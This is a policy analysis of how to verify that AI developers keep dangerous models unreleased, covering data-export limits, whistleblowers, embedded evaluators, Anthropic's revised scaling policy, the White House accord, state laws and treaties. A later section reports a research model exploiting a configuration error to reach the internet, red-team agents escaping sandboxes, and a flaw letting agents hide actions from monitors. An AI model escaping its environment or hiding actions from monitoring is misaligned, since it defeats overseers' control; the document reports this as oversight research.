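At the lowest bandwidth limit, several hundred employees could still work with the model, but sending out a copy of the weights would take three months. The limit would also prevent the developer from secretly serving many customers. In practice, staff might need more bandwidth, for instance to move images or large amounts of software. The limit would have to cover every connection, and inspectors would still need to control what people carried out of the building.

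Parts of such a check already exist as security measures. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold its model weights, to make theft harder. These limits are a weak check on Anthropic itself, because it sets them and can lift them.

By comparison, the JCPOA aimed for a year's warning, which Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent would have cut to about nine days. Thirteen minutes is too short for a meeting, let alone an inspection. Once a copy has reached someone else's chips, the developer can't switch it off, so any safeguard against copying has to work beforehand. But the developer can end private access through its own computers at any time, so discovering such access a week late would still be useful.

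*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips. Inspectors could use this evidence in other checks, such as comparing a developer's log with the traffic it should have produced. The method could be more relevant than most to a model that is being held back, because answers to outside users have to leave the cluster, although the traffic record alone would not show who those users were.

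Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring inference critical to many possible agreements, but difficult because inspectors must know about every running copy of the model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights in one data centre and closely monitoring it. This is probably the best starting point for verifying non-deployment, because inspectors could guard one known site instead of searching a whole country. A developer that had already spread copies across several sites would first have to gather or delete them, and inspectors would have to trust its claim that it had found them all.

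### Asking the people who would know

An employee may know that a customer has private access to a model even if no instrument has recorded it. Informants have revealed secret nuclear work, including Taiwan's reprocessing and the underground plant at Dimona. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could have detected the programme, and it was defectors who exposed it.

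Governments can encourage such reports with money and legal protection. Wasil and colleagues cite the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people reported the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch and received $83 million from a $415 million settlement. But a determined employer might prevent staff from contacting an inspector, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person. If inspectors routinely interview many people, an employer will also find it harder to work out who raised a concern.

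Interviews are especially useful for checking internal use, which may involve no outside customers or unusual traffic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether anyone is doing forbidden research, including whistleblowers, automated reviews of code and sting operations. A developer that used a held model to help build its successor would leave evidence in its code, and its engineers would remember it. But reading all that code would reveal many trade secrets, and an automated reviewer would itself need checking.

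Staff will help with checks only if they think it is safe. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make interviews with staff less informative, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

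### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea for OpenAI. At the end of the month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

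Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review METR published in October 2025. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced a much broader arrangement, in which a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

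The evaluators still had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic feared leaks of the design because the evaluators may also work for other companies, although Anthropic would generally try to share the design when the need was strong enough. The lack of access to customer data is a bigger problem for checking a promise not to deploy a model. Evaluators would need some way to confirm that no customer account was connected to the held model, though they might not need to read customers' conversations to do so.

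In September Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models during training, follow deployment decisions, talk to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Such access would give inspectors much of what they need to check that a model is being held back. But in October Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's as still at an early stage, with more limited access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed approval to publish.

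As of 19 October, OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedding evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In a post that CNBC quoted, the company said it was finalising contracts and would announce details within weeks.

#### Who pays and who chooses

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Accenture, by contrast, is paid by Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

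Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to enter. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a regulator sends bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Similarly, Israel decided when Americans could visit Dimona and what they could see. METR's people are at Anthropic continuously and have far better access than those visitors had, but they have no legal authority to demand it.

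#### The right to publish

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

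The terms Anthropic announced ten days later let the company require redactions in narrow categories but not veto METR's findings. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR had also asked developers to allow prompt publication and private interviews with staff.

METR's two reports of 5 November give an idea of how redaction works in practice. They came from a separate project that began before the September promise, so they do not test the new terms directly. METR had 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. It could share its main conclusions freely, but it says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe the important gaps.

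Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and the IAEA also keeps much of what it learns confidential. But the IAEA answers to a board of 35 governments, whereas readers of METR's report have to trust METR.

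METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Being able to publish this disagreement shows that METR has some independence. It remains untested whether METR could publish a finding that Anthropic had secretly given someone a model that was being held back.

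### How manageable the problem is

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most hopeful answer. Baker examined treaties on nonproliferation, arms limits and test bans, and found that the strongest widely used verification system in each group had no known major failures. Each of these systems had replaced a weaker one, and some of the weaker ones had failed badly. He concluded that, "with certain preparations", the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control.

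The preparations are substantial. Someone must develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing what they are running, and governments must set up a limited inspection system that they can expand later. Baker's record of success also counts only known failures, so it would not include a well-hidden violation.

Scher and Thiergart are also fairly hopeful about verification in general. They think it is probably feasible even at short notice if governments want it enough to admit inspectors. Inspectors' access could often make up for missing technology. But they found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Baker's conclusion and warns that each comparison with an existing inspection system has significant limits.

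Koopmanschap and Barten identify hidden computing capacity as the weakest point in verification. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous ability requires, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. They expect checks at known sites and on chip production to remain more reliable.

These judgements differ less than they seem to, because they all mainly concern training. Baker limited his conclusion to training on very large numbers of specialised chips. A model that is being held back needs perhaps 16 chips to run and 13 minutes to copy, so his conclusion does not apply to it without further preparation.

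| Method | Use against secret training | Use against secret access to a held model | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Limits the size of a run | Very little | Partial public estimates; inspections proposed |
| Images and power records | Find large sites | Almost none | Small test of images, reliable only above 10 megawatts |
| Logs and re-running | Strong if the log is complete | Needs reliable records of who sent each request | Proposed |
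| Limits on outgoing data | Strong between separate groups of chips | Slow down copying and cap outside use | In use as company security; proposed for verification |
| Records of all traffic | Evidence for other checks | Could reveal unexplained answers leaving the site | Proposed |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Useful | Useful, especially for internal use | Long used in other fields; little protection so far in AI |
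| Embedded evaluators | Useful at the company that admits them | Useful if they can see who has access | Begun at Anthropic |

The most useful methods for checking that a model is being held back depend on people and on the developer's cooperation. An embedded evaluator who could see access records, interview staff privately and monitor outgoing connections could give reasonable assurance that a declared model had stayed where the developer said it was. This would be the kind of modest first system that Baker recommends. The evaluator still could not rule out an undeclared copy elsewhere, and the known ways of searching for one work only when it runs on thousands of chips.

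## What could bind an AI developer to such a promise

If an evaluator found that a developer had secretly given someone a model it had promised to hold back, the consequences would depend on where the promise came from. A developer can make the promise in its own policy, agree to it with others in a contract or joint pledge, or be required by national law to hold the model back. Governments could also agree to such a requirement in a treaty and then impose it on their companies.

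| Source of the promise | Who may inspect | Who judges | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Whoever the company invites | Its executives and board | Reputation; perhaps a regulator's action if the company misled the public |
| Joint pledge | Whoever each company chooses | The companies themselves | Reputation |
| Contract | Whoever the parties agree on | A court or arbitrator | Damages, or a court order |
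| National law | The agency named in the law, if the law gives it access | Regulators and courts | Fines, or an order to restrict the model |
| Treaty | An international body that states admit | The other states | Lost benefits or sanctions for the state, which must then deal with the company |

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that policy as saying Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

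The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It explains that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In a post about the change, Anthropic gave three further reasons. The first was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one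 company might be unable to build some safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In February it defined such models as ones that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

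- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. By 8 July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but nobody could hold the company to this statement of intent. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower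 any of its existing safeguards.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

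Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect, whereas a state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive the public, so a secret breach of a published promise could lead a regulator to act, but an open change of policy is much harder to challenge.

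Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. He asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing hard, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If they were following Anthropic's example, they may now follow it in dropping the promise too.

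### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some work anyway. It announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI had announced on 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, that it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

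OpenAI's 11-day pause in September began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

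In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

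The flaws OpenAI found suggest its September pause was worthwhile. The pauses also show that a developer will sometimes stop without a firm public pledge. But both companies decided for themselves when to stop and when their repairs were good enough, and the pauses lasted only days or weeks. A developer that stops for 11 days gives up little to its competitors. No developer is yet known to have held back its best model for a year while a rival sold something similar.

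### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

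The monitoring covers "training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so the accord reaches models that a company has not released. The signatories also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. But they set no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or keep it from the public. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as designed but would have no agreed limit to compare the model with.

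Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor and the accord specifies no single testing method. The signatories plan to develop standards together. The text acknowledges that lawmakers may later turn the measures into law, but until then the accord imposes no legal penalty on a company that ignores them.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. A government task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI in early February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI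 Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm calls the accord a light regulatory approach. In June, by contrast, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before public release.

A contract could be stricter. Two developers could agree to hold back models above a stated capability threshold, give the same evaluator access and pay a fixed sum for any breach. A court could enforce the agreement, but normally only the two developers could sue, and they could also agree to release the models after all without anyone else's consent. Competition regulators may also object when rivals agree to keep products off the market, even for safety reasons. Governments could reduce that risk by approving such agreements in advance.

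### What the law requires for an unreleased model

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is unusually explicit about internal use. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which excludes use by the developer's own staff. But it separately requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

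California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This gives the promises in the framework legal force, but the company writes them, chooses which to include, and can change them if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses such laws in a separate compliance framework, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break California law.

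SB 53 gives the state no general right to inspect models. The attorney general can ask a court to fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The fine is probably too small to deter a company that expects a large profit from releasing a model, though the publicity and the lawsuit might cost it more.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties close to California's. New York is still stricter in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million.

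The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers. The Commission can demand access to the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them and require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. Since August 2026 it can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of that size could matter to any developer. But the duties mainly concern models that a provider places on the European market. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, yet a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices probably falls outside the Act.

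These laws have made developers disclose more about unreleased models, but none forbids a company outright from keeping a dangerous model and using it internally. American export controls provided the clearest case in 2026 of a government controlling who could use a restricted model, when they interrupted access to Claude Mythos 5. Governments can therefore act quickly when they already have the legal power, even if they acquired it for another purpose.

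### From a treaty to a company

A treaty would bind states, which would then have to bind their companies. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already bind private chemical firms through national laws. An AI treaty could require governments to license the most capable models, admit international inspectors to private data centres and punish unauthorised release. The other members would judge whether a government was enforcing the rules.

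The United States and China have not agreed to anything comparable. In September, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

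According to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise covers how the technology is used and would not stop either country's developers from training or releasing any model.

An incident channel would still have some value. If an American model escaped its controls and attacked computers in China, or the reverse, a quick explanation could keep the attacked country's government from treating the attack as deliberate. Such a channel can exist before any limits are agreed. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles. But the JCPOA's Joint Commission had detailed limits to interpret, and American and Chinese officials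 have none, so they can discuss an incident but have no agreed rule for calling it a breach.

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would stifle it, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Xi has called for more international cooperation, but mainly on open-source AI and wider access for developing countries, which would not help keep dangerous models private. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad.

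### What a developer would receive

A government could offer an AI developer inducements like those that helped persuade some states to stop short of a nuclear weapon. It could provide public contracts, faster approval for data centres, help in protecting model weights or a limit on legal liability. It could also threaten to withhold chips or licences. The White House Accord offers none of these inducements to a developer that holds back a model.

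A developer would probably value a limit on its rivals most. If it withholds a dangerous model and a competitor releases an equivalent one three months later, its restraint protects the public for at most three months, however long it keeps its own model private. It also loses customers and the income that would have paid for its next model. This is the core of Anthropic's case against pausing alone.

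The argument is weaker when a short delay is enough. Anthropic's delay of less than three months with Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders time to look for flaws in their software. A delay that short would help much less against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

A promise could also depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's second promise to delay works this way, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting good enough evidence about each, its chance of getting it for all five would be only about a third. If every developer made the same kind of promise, each might wait for another to prove its safety first.

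Dario Amodei addressed this problem in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress among developers, and finally cooperating globally. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. But Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first step. The order makes sense because evaluators could supply the evidence that conditional promises need. However, they would not give a developer a reason to accept a limit that would make it lose its lead.

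Opponents of a slowdown think staying ahead provides safety. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A stronger model can help defenders find and repair flaws. But his argument supports building the model and sharing it with defenders, which a developer could do without releasing it to everyone. It also gives China the same reason to continue developing its own models.

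### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

In their 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", with authority over projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers could deploy their systems. Baker's findings on nuclear arms control support part of this case, and the small number of chip makers gives governments a place to start. A new body would not need all these powers at once, since the IAEA gained wider powers only after 1991.

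Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject nonproliferation as a model for AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that limits would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. They also argue that keeping AI in a few hands would create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by improving its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

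Their objection matters more the longer a developer needs to hold back. A nuclear bomb always needs kilograms of fissile material, so inspectors can keep counting the same thing. The computing power needed for a dangerous model has no such fixed minimum. A permanent ban on a given ability would therefore become harder to enforce each year, but a delay of several months could work and would give defenders time to build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

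The comparison also holds only if some government wants the promise kept. The US government could pressure American AI developers through chips, contracts and export licences. But it is relying on them to stay ahead of China, much as it relied on Pakistan for help during the Soviet-Afghan war.
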